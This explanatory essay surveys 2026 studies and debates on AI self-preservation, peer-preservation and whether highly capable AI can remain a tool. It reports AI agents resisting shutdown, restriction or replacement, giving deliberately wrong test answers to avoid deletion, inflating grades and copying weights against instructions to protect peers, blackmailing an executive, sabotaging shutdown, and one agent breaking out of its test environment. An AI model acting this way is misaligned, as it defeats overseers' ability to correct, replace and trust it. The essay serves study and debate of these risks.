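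Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the principal wanted did not happen. Agents most often resisted requests to give up access or computing power, at 69%, while their resistance to shutdown requests was near the middle of the range.

Zhang and colleagues' 26.4% counts any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, so it doesn't estimate how often models are motivated by survival. In 43% of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which could be politeness. Many of the scenarios also combine every condition the researchers expected to encourage resistance, including permanent deletion, a poor fallback and nobody checking.

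Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may be false, so the researchers changed one feature of the scenarios at a time to see which cases disappeared. Before any changes, agents cited their own fate in 10% of episodes and the task in 12%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, own-fate cases fell to 3% of episodes and task cases stayed at 12%. When they arranged for the work to continue without the agent, task cases fell to about 6% and own-fate cases did not change.

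If agents invented their reasons at random, the two kinds of case would have declined together. The result suggests that resistance has at least two separate sources, but the study did not change both features at once, so it does not show whether they interact.

Four matched pairs of scenarios ask the agent for the same decision and change who or what bears the cost.

| Decision | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
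|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% when it will monitor the agent | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a human employee |
| Take a short knowledge test | 24% when a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% when the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% when the memory holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% when it holds no such notes |
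| List the services that must survive a cost cut | 64% when an ordinary tool would go | 51% when the agent would go |

In the first two pairs, agents seem to protect themselves. In the third, they mostly protect the clinic, though telling somebody about the notes would have been enough. In the last, agents bent the rule at least as often to save an ordinary tool (64%) as to save themselves (51%), so the 51% rate alone isn't good evidence of a strong wish to survive. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents care more about tools than about themselves.

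The two kinds of definition also lead to different conclusions about the knowledge test. Agents that avoided deletion did so by deliberately giving wrong answers. Those answers count as failures if intelligence is defined by task success, but as intelligent behavior if it is defined by benefit to the agent, provided that continued operation benefits the agent.

### Swapping roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent judgments rather than resistance. They showed a model the test scores of a system in use and a candidate replacement whose average score was up to five percentage points higher. The model judged each case twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation bias if the model recommended keeping the old system in the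 first role but replacing it in the second.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models favored whichever system they were cast as more than 40% of the time. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models often invented costs of switching when cast as the current system, then dismissed the same costs when cast as its replacement. A motive to complete the assigned task does not explain this well, because the company's work would have gone better with the new system.

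But the "self" in this experiment is only a role in the instructions, and a model may argue for that role as a barrister argues for a client, without identifying with it. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders. Models playing the candidate agreed with the outsiders' verdicts, while models playing the system in use often did not. This places the bias in the role of the system in use, but it does not rule out advocacy, because an advocate for the weaker side has to depart further from the evidence.

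Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% in its reasoning version. Apparently, the models accept a successor more readily if it is a continuation of the same system. A low rate isn't always a good sign. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores.

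### Protecting other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested also protected other models, at rates of up to 99% for peers with a good record of cooperation. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone. The models learned about the other agent from documents they read while working.

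*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated an earlier study with five of its eight models. In some scenarios, the model grades another agent, and an honest grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it manages the storage that holds the other agent's weights. In the original study, models inflated grades or saved weights against instructions, and did so more often for agents they had worked well with. The replication found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

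The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job if they received a low grade. Four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, which counts against the idea that models are loyal to their own kind. Shared weights cannot explain this result the way shared genes explain the bee's sacrifice, because a model and an employee have no weights in common. Potter's team suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Either explanation would also account for why the models protected the employee.

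The models' protective behavior overrode their assigned task, so they were not protecting that task. Whether they were protecting themselves depends on what an AI's "self" includes, but no plausible definition includes the employee. Potter and colleagues also found stronger self-preservation when another agent was present, which we would not expect if the behavior came from the task or from a fixed wish to survive.

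### Three explanations

If the *task explanation* is right, the resistance is derived self-preservation and should disappear when the work is finished, cancelled or competently handled by others. The Gemini results and the cancelled software tasks fit this very well, as does the fall in task cases when the pharmacy and other workplaces could manage without the agent. The deliberate failures in the knowledge test fit badly, because answering wrongly spoils the agent's only task. A defender could reply that the agent is considering the tasks it would do later, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

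The *character explanation* is that models copy self-preservation from human writing, or from a character that developers have trained them to play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate the people and fictional characters in that text. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model also draws on what it has read about AIs, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

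For example, the three researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had rewarded this. They also note that comfort with being turned off is rare in fiction, so a model has few examples of it to copy.

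This explanation predicts that resistance will change with the role a model plays and with how a situation is described, and that it will extend to colleagues. The role-swap and peer experiments fit these predictions. But human writing includes both characters who accept death and characters who will do anything to survive, so the explanation can accommodate almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test it by changing what models are trained on. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training data produced better-behaved assistants. The same method could compare models trained on many stories about AIs calmly accepting shutdown with models trained on none.

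The *final-goal explanation* is that models have acquired self-preservation as a goal in itself. If so, they should try to preserve themselves even when they have no task or an equally good successor is ready, and they should do so when the threat is described in many different ways. The best evidence for this is the own-fate cases and the blackmail of an executive who planned to replace the model with one that had the same aims. Gemini complied fully after learning that it would be wiped, which is evidence against any strong goal of this kind, at least in that model.

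The explanations can also be true together, because the character explanation is about where a motive comes from and the other two are about what it is for. A model might learn from novels to play a character that values its survival as an end in itself, and that character would have basic self-preservation. An agent with tools can still do real damage while playing a character.

### What the results cannot separate

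The fall in own-fate cases from 10% to 3% is probably the best single piece of evidence for a motive to survive, yet all three explanations can account for it. A restricted agent continues to exist, which is what it would protect if survival were its final goal. It also keeps some chance of doing useful work in future. And it no longer faces "permanent decommissioning", with no copy or backup, which is the sort of phrase that comes just before an AI rebels in a story. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary the agent's survival, its future usefulness and the tone of the description independently. For instance, it could offer an agent permanent preservation with no further work, described in plain, undramatic language.

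A model's stated reasons are limited evidence of why it resists. Zhang and colleagues had the written thinking of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for 79 episodes in which it resisted. In 35 of these, the thinking was mainly about the model's own survival, but its reply to the person included this reason in only 17 of the 35. Written thinking is better evidence than the reply, though it may also differ from what drives the behaviour. Kimi K3's thinking mentioned its survival in 97% of episodes but was mostly about the users who depended on it, and the model resisted in 29%. Some apparent resistance has no motive behind it, as when a weaker model promises to act and then ends the conversation too early.

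The scenarios are also artificial. In the same study, one language model played every human and stopped replying once it had handed over the decision, so no agent had to argue with an annoyed employer. Kimi K3 and a Qwen model wrote in at least 95% of episodes that they were probably in a test, but they resisted anyway. Telling agents that it was an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68% to 60%, so suspicion of a test does not seem to be the main cause of the resistance. That suspicion still makes it harder to predict what the same models would do in a real hospital.

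### Do more capable models resist more?

Self-preservation does not seem to come simply from good planning, because better planners have not so far shown more of it. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of its episodes, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Migliarini and colleagues compared models' self-preservation bias with their scores on a test of graduate-level science. GPT-5.2 scored 90.3% on the test and showed the bias in 61.3% of cases, while Mistral-Nemo scored 35.4% and showed it in 76.9%. *Peer preservation in LLMs* found that larger Qwen3.5 models protected other agents less, though the decline was uneven.

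More time to think also had mixed effects. It reduced the role-swap bias in the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested this way. In the peer experiments, it made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect theirs less.

These comparisons favour LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. They do not refute Omohundro, because he predicted self-protection only where nobody counteracts it, and developers train their best models heavily to accept correction. Capable models may also be better at recognising a test. The reasoning version of one Qwen model showed less role-swap bias when told that it was in an evaluation (19.7%, down from 33.2%), while the bias of the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

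## Whether a highly capable system can be a tool

If good planning does not bring self-preservation with it, people may be able to build very capable systems that remain tools. Sceptics tend to reply that a system as capable as that would have its own goals. But "having its own goals" can mean any of three things:

- *a stake*: things can go well or badly for the system itself
- *lasting goals*: the system keeps pursuing a goal from one task to the next
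- *free action*: the system acts on the world without waiting for anyone's approval

| System | Stake | Lasting goals | Free action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route planner such as Google Maps | No | No | No |
| A coding agent that may run any command until its one task is done | No | No | Yes |
| A program that works towards a saver's pension for decades but needs approval for every trade | No | Yes | No |
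| A thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dormant seed | Yes | No | No |
| A sheepdog that moves the flock only on command | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fox, or Di Paolo's proposed robot that might refuse to work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table includes no system that has a stake and free action but no lasting goals. Such a system may not exist, because recurring needs such as hunger give lasting goals to any animal that acts for itself.

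A thermostat has a lasting goal and is free to act, but people don't worry about it because it can only switch the heating on and off. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads research, makes a similar point by dividing agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and *affordances* (the actions open to a system). LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

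A tool-like system pursues no goals of its own between uses, but it can still act freely while in use. Most of the debate about tools has been about free action and lasting goals, whereas agent-benefit definitions depend on whether things can go well or badly for the system itself.

### Giving advice and taking action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared an AI catastrophe, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would most increase some quantity *P*. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection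 2* reproduces, is Google Maps. He says it is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

Suppose someone asks a program how to prevent human suffering, and it finds that killing everyone and curing all diseases both score well. A person who reads both plans will reject the first, but an agent might carry it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example. Drivers want a short trip, the program looks for one, and anyone can see whether the route makes sense. Nobody could read every consequence of a plan to cure a disease, so a program that proposed one would have to choose which consequences to mention and how to describe them. To do that well, it would have to predict the reader's reaction. A program that chooses words for their effect on a reader is acting on the world, even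 if it only prints text.

This is a good objection to programs that optimise their explanations, but many tools don't do that. A planner could report the same ten quantities for every plan, much as food labels list the same nutrients for every food, without any model of the reader. Those ten might leave out the effect that matters most, so people would still depend on whoever chose the quantities.

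Even if tools are safe, people may turn them into agents. The independent writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they perform better. The pressure comes from users, so the argument doesn't require tools to want anything, despite the title. Suppose an agent books a complicated trip in 200 steps of one second each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step. The job takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds without approvals and about 1 hour and 43 minutes with them. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the supervised job by less than two minutes, so as agents get faster, approvals take up a larger share of the total time.

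Gwern also expects agents to learn and reason better, because they can choose what data to look at, how long to think and which software to use. This advantage does not always require acting freely in the world. For example, a theorem-proving program that chooses which lemma to try next affects only its own calculations.

Confining a system to answering questions would not remove every danger either. Gwern points out that the system might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make questions about the world easier to answer. Both dangers assume that the system is trying to answer well over many questions, which is a lasting goal. Preventing a system from acting freely therefore does not settle whether it has lasting goals.

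### Do lasting goals come with intelligence?

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited job, instead of a single agent. One of those jobs could be developing new services. His essay *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) explains why he does not expect lasting goals by default.

An organism has to stay alive continuously, repair itself and reproduce, or its line ends. A model doesn't have to do any of this, because engineers can copy it, update it, or leave it unused for a month and restart it. Training selects parameters for how well they perform tasks, not for how long the system lasts. Even a program that learns by playing a game for reward is learning to win, which is different from learning to want to play. Drexler calls the result *responsive agency*, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone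 gives it a task or role.

He distinguishes lasting knowledge from lasting goals. A company can pool what a thousand delivery robots learn and send the improvements to all of them. The knowledge lasts for years without any individual robot having to last that long.

Drexler proposes dividing the work of large projects as organisations do. If a city wanted a tram line, some models could draft routes and others could estimate the cost and noise of each. The council would then choose a route. Other models would carry out the jobs with fixed budgets and limited authority, and others would check the results. Each model could be as intelligent as its makers could make it, because the limits are on what it may do and spend.

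Drexler thinks his side has the easier burden of proof. Those who say that intelligence brings dangerous autonomy need this to be true of every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only one capable design that avoids it. Such a design would show that a capable system can be a tool, but not that companies will choose to build it that way. Drexler accepts that imitation of people, some kinds of training and deliberate design can all produce systems that pursue goals. He also expects systems selected to please people to do serious harm even without goals, as social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement.

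In a footnote, Drexler calls definitions based only on achieving goals too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a question is surely intelligent. Legg and Hutter could reply that a good answer achieves the questioner's goal. Drexler's objection works only if the goal has to be the system's own, which a task-success definition does not require.

Boudry agrees with much of this and blames the word "goal" for the confusion. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes two meanings of the word. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and belong to a self strongly inclined to preserve itself. The goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. In an essay for Human Progress, he gives the example of a chess program, which will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate.

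Boudry's distinction suits chess programs and foxes, but it groups together properties that can occur separately. An agent could pursue a broad aim for months, in many contexts, without a self or any stake in the outcome. One reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. Another described an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If that account is accurate, the agent did not need malice or a survival instinct to do damage.

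Boudry also writes that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown. This is too strong, since OpenAI's o3 sabotaged attempts to shut it down, although he could fairly answer that o3 did so to finish its maths problems, not to preserve itself.

His remedy is to make goals conditional, so that a system pursues its target only while it is running and subject to further instructions. Perhaps a clause would also cancel its whole reward if it resists shutdown. The coffee robot's expected reward is 0.90 if it leaves its off switch alone. If people detect resistance with probability *d*, the expected reward for resisting is 1 − *d*, so the robot resists only when *d* is below 0.1. With a hundred cups to deliver, the two rewards become 90 and 100 × (1 − *d*), and the threshold is still 0.1. Unlike a fixed penalty, the clause does not become a weaker deterrent as the task grows.

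But the clause gives no protection when shutdown is certain. The robot then gets nothing by complying, so it has nothing to lose by resisting, and any chance of escaping detection makes resistance worthwhile.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) wants to avoid such calculations by building a system, which he calls *Scientist AI*, that does not care what happens. He compares current language models to actors, because training teaches them first to imitate people and then to please them. He would prefer to train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say.

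The design of Scientist AI starts with its training data. Suppose a job applicant tells an interviewer, "I agree with you." A language model learns to produce that sentence in similar situations. The data for Scientist AI would instead record that the applicant *said* they agreed, which is true even if they were lying to get the job. The system would have to estimate separately how likely it is that they did agree. Users could then ask what is likely to be true, rather than what a person would say.

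Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the rest of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a *predictor*, which estimates the probability of one statement given others. Training pushes these estimates towards those an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. For hard questions, a second component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

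The training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes the bank fail. If engineers rewarded forecasts for coming true, a predictor could learn to make such forecasts because they are self-fulfilling. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data. Engineers could add later events to the data when they retrain it, but only as further facts to explain.

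Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each turn. The predictor outputs a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, and that becomes the real chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 without ever being wrong, by outputting 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images. If it outputs 75% at 3, it has to output 25% at −3, so it cannot steer to 10, which would require 75% at both. It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

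Any free action comes from separate code that people can inspect. Before the code releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much giving that answer, rather than no answer, would raise the probability of a harm people have specified. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm above a set limit despite this safeguard. They prove that

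probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Untrained predictors can be grouped by how far their estimates are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines, and the only hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000.

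Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence, which matters because real errors often share a cause. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

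Commercial selection could also favor predictors for their effects on people. Even if engineers don't choose between versions of a predictor by their effects after release, a company that kept only the predictors its customers liked would be selecting for those effects.

### Scientist AI in 2026

Most of Scientist AI is still a plan. The July 2026 paper lists what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves most experiments to future work. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. The Logic reports that LawZero's more modest immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

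A guardrail is a good first use for such a system, which can predict that an action will hurt someone without taking any action itself. Bengio compares the guardrail to a prison guard who holds the keys and must not be deceptive, even if the prisoner is. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

One objection is that a system that only observes cannot learn what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that correlations alone do not identify causes, and that learners must either act or make assumptions about causes. But learners can also use the results of other people's actions. A medical student learns which drugs work from trials that other people ran, and Scientist AI's data would include experimental results. The objection is stronger for questions that no one has yet investigated, because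 somebody has to choose and run the next experiment.

Perhaps for that reason, Bengio no longer wants to stop at prediction. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, reports that Bengio now thinks the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be that sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a subject of current research and says the safety argument does not by itself cover them.

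### LeCun's objection

After Bengio argued for prediction without goals at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, LeCun disagreed in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026): "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but his reason was that they have no objectives and merely emulate the people whose text they learned from. He would build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety constraints they cannot break.

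LeCun had already described this approach in a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, where he called for systems that plan actions to fulfil an objective and are safe by design. The planning depends on a model of the world. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there in April that today's AI is "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

LeCun and Bengio disagree partly because "objective" has several meanings. It can mean the score that engineers use in training, the purpose of the person who uses the system, or an outcome that the system works towards while it runs. Bengio's predictor has a training score, and its users have purposes, so LeCun is right that it involves objectives. But a system can be useful without working towards any outcome, provided that someone else decides what to do with its answers. A tide table, for example, is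 useful to sailors but does nothing to bring about the high water it predicts.

The two designs differ less once a system has to act. LeCun's planner must predict the effects of its actions well, and Bengio's predictor needs code around it to choose actions. Both also depend on people to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a description of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend.

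Bengio and his colleagues reply that their predictor can manage with an imperfect description because training never pushes it to find the gaps. LeCun's planner would search for any plan that met its goal within the constraints, so it might well find a gap, as the coffee robot could by locking the kitchen door. This difference favours Bengio's design as long as the predictor only answers questions. If the code around the predictor searched thousands of plans for one that passed the guardrail, that search could find the same gaps.

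### Does great ability need a stake?

None of these designs gives the system anything to lose. If great ability required such a stake, all of them would reach a limit, and defenders of agent-benefit definitions could say they had identified something intelligence needs. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested whether having a stake helps.

Man and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. A network's *learning rate* sets how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, learning becomes unstable. In their network, "eating" a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate, and eating one from 0 to 4 lowered it.

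In the example settings, the network made this choice once every 100 images. It guessed the digit, then tested the new rate and the current rate on the last 100 images. If the new rate gave better accuracy, the network ate the digit. Otherwise it rejected the digit and kept its current rate.

The researchers simulated a changing world by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every 0 was labeled "nine" and every 9 "zero". They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose learning rate changed at random, and ran each version 20 times.

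With no swaps, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. Up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data, the network with needs did only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the network with the constant rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the one with needs kept improving. Results on pictures of clothing were similar. When periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, the network with needs raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in the later calm periods.

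Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability, because a network that misidentifies a digit may also mispredict the digit's effect on it. Their published pseudocode does not support this explanation. The network's own guess determines whether the rate would go up or down, and if the network accepts the change, it gets exactly the one it tested. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it tests a higher rate instead of a lower one and can still reject it, so the mistake itself does not harm the network.

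A simpler explanation is that the network did well because it could test a new learning rate and keep it if it helped. To check this, one could build a network that considers a higher or lower rate at random, with no digits to eat, and keeps whichever works better. If it did equally well, the supposed need to eat would have added nothing. Man and colleagues didn't include this comparison or test their network against standard methods that adjust learning automatically. Later work on self-regulating networks, such as *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), cites the experiment, but nobody seems to have repeated it directly.

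The model that proved VP ≠ VNP is much stronger evidence on the other side, because it solved a problem that had defeated experts for decades, though it had nothing to gain. This makes it very hard to maintain that great ability always requires a stake. Someone who thinks a stake matters can answer that the rules of algebra never change, whereas the network with needs did best when the rules kept changing. A stake could therefore still help in unstable surroundings, though this experiment gives little reason to think it does.

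### The pull towards agents

If capable systems don't need a stake, companies have no obvious reason to give them one, though they do have strong reasons to give these systems lasting goals and freedom to act. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said companies had a huge commercial incentive to build systems that plan over longer periods, because replacing some human jobs requires it.

LawZero says the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents that can plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people perform. According to Brown University, LeCun said in his April talk that everybody in AI was talking about systems that can act in the world. Boudry, who is calmer than most about AI, warned in his Human Progress essay that today's agents are too unpredictable to be given unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

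An agent that can send email and spend money is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it acts instead of only advising. It is less clear whether the agent is tool-like, since it might work while its user is asleep but is still supposed to serve the user's aims. Gwern predicts that people will accept such agents for their convenience. If they do, they will give up some control, but an agent does not gain a stake in the outcome just by acting freely.

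Users and companies can get most of the convenience without giving up all control. In the example of the complicated trip, an agent that asked for approval only before its two payments would take 4 minutes and 20 seconds, one minute longer than an agent that never asked.

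## How the choice of definition changes arguments about AI risk

How much companies should let AI agents do without approval depends on how dangerous the agents are, and arguments about that danger often rely on the word "intelligence". *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a way to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word, which is to ban the word and ask both sides to restate their disagreement. In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If the words "go round" are banned, they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. But two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer would still disagree about who held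 the knife if "murderer" were banned.

The same test works on a single argument. A reader can replace the word "intelligence" with the speaker's own definition and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does not, the argument needs a further premise about the world.

### Lee: a tool without an agenda

Lee told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter in 2023 that AI is a potentially dangerous tool, and that calling it a superhuman intelligence implies that it has its own agenda. His argument is roughly this:

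1. Intelligence is the ability to solve complex problems for the purpose of life.
2. AI systems are not alive and do not make decisions for their own benefit.
3. So AI is not a superhuman intelligence.
4. A superhuman intelligence would have its own agenda.
5. So AI has no agenda of its own and depends on the parameters that people set.

Once Lee's definition replaces the word "intelligence", the third step only repeats that AI does not solve problems for the sake of its own life. The conclusion doesn't follow from that, because something such as a fox can have an agenda without being a superhuman intelligence. Lee needs the factual premise that a system with nothing to gain pursues only the aims people gave it. This is true of calculators but doubtful for the models that broke their instructions to protect another agent, since nobody had given them that aim and they had nothing obvious to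 gain from it.

Lee also wants laws against AI tools that can injure people, a position that doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence. But his definition doesn't count against the idea that AI is too dangerous for widespread public use, although according to the News-Letter he thinks it does. Dynamite has no agenda either, and it is still dangerous enough that governments restrict who can buy it.

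### Harari: from evolution to AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a more alarming argument at Davos in January, in a talk that the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records:

1. Four billion years of evolution show that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate".
2. AI agents can acquire the will to survive, and have already learned to lie.
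3. Anything that can think is an agent and not just a tool.
4. AI can think, or soon will.
5. So AI may take power from the people who use it.

Harari compares AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a British king hired to fight his enemies, and who then took over the country.

Harari's argument would be clearer without the word "think", which he uses in two senses. He says that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. In that sense, the third premise means that anything good at putting words in order is an agent, and he gives no reason to believe this. When he warns about the consequences, he uses "think" to mean having aims of one's own. The mercenaries were dangerous because they had, in his phrase, "a mind of their own", meaning that they wanted things their employer did not.

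The premise about evolution is too broad, since limpets survive without deception, by clinging to rocks. Animals that deceive do so because deception helped their ancestors reproduce. To extend this to AI, Harari needs the factual premise that AI systems undergo the same kind of selection, in which the systems best at keeping themselves going spread. Boudry and Friederich argue that this premise is false as long as people choose which systems to copy.

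*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that it may soon become true, and this version of the argument doesn't require AI to think or want anything. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that evolving AI might be dangerous long before it surpasses human abilities. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without any plan, because the drugs kill the ones that aren't resistant. Incomplete attempts to remove self-copying AI could likewise leave behind the systems that are hardest to remove. Boudry replies that people have fought computer viruses in much the same way for decades without a catastrophe. Because this dispute is about facts, no definition of intelligence would settle it.

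Lying is also poor evidence of a will to survive. Harari has often told how GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle by claiming to have impaired vision. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the model to hire somebody and had given it a false name and a credit card. The model invented the excuse itself, but it did so to complete an assigned task.

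### LeCun and Zador: no instinct, no danger

The argument that LeCun and Zador made in Scientific American leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal with knowledge and skill, and it does not supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So they have no survival instinct and no drive to dominate.
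5. So people are unlikely to end up under the control of machines by accident.

The first premise depends on the definition. If intelligence means skill at reaching goals, it doesn't include a wish to survive. LeCun and Zador add some evidence from animals. Orangutans are among the most intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

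On Lee's definition the first premise would be false, because behaviour has to serve the purpose of life to count as intelligent. Yet Lee, LeCun and Zador all believe that AI can solve hard problems and has no survival instinct. They disagree about whether AI is intelligent because Lee uses the word differently from LeCun and Zador.

LeCun and Zador's fourth step depends on the premise that only natural selection could give a machine such a drive. Companies could also build one in, or a model could learn one from human writing. The last step depends on another factual premise, that machines would have to want dominance to get it. Russell has compared humanity's possible future to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on people. Few people want to dominate gorillas, but people cut down their forests for timber and farmland.

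### Russell and Hinton: a reason to stay on

Russell and Hinton argue that a machine doesn't need an instinct to protect itself:

1. An intelligent agent takes actions that are likely to achieve its goals.
2. An agent that is off can achieve almost none of its goals.
3. So an intelligent agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay on.
4. So it will try to stay on.

In the coffee robot argument, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. This argument is interesting only if intelligence is defined as success at tasks. If intelligence had to serve the agent's own survival, the definition would already include the self-preservation that the argument is meant to establish.

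Replacing the word "intelligence" with its definition shows that being able to reach goals is different from pursuing one. The model that proved VP ≠ VNP still has its mathematical ability when its weights are stored unused on a disk, but a stored file isn't pursuing anything. A high test score is evidence only of ability. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry similarly objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

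The missing factual premise is that the system is pursuing a goal that shutdown would interrupt. To conclude that the system would act on its reason to avoid shutdown, Russell and Hinton must also assume that it can resist and that resisting would set the goal back less than shutdown would. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) includes the main condition in its description of the thesis, which is that a capable system may have a reason to stay active if doing so helps it complete its goal. Hinton's version leaves this condition out.

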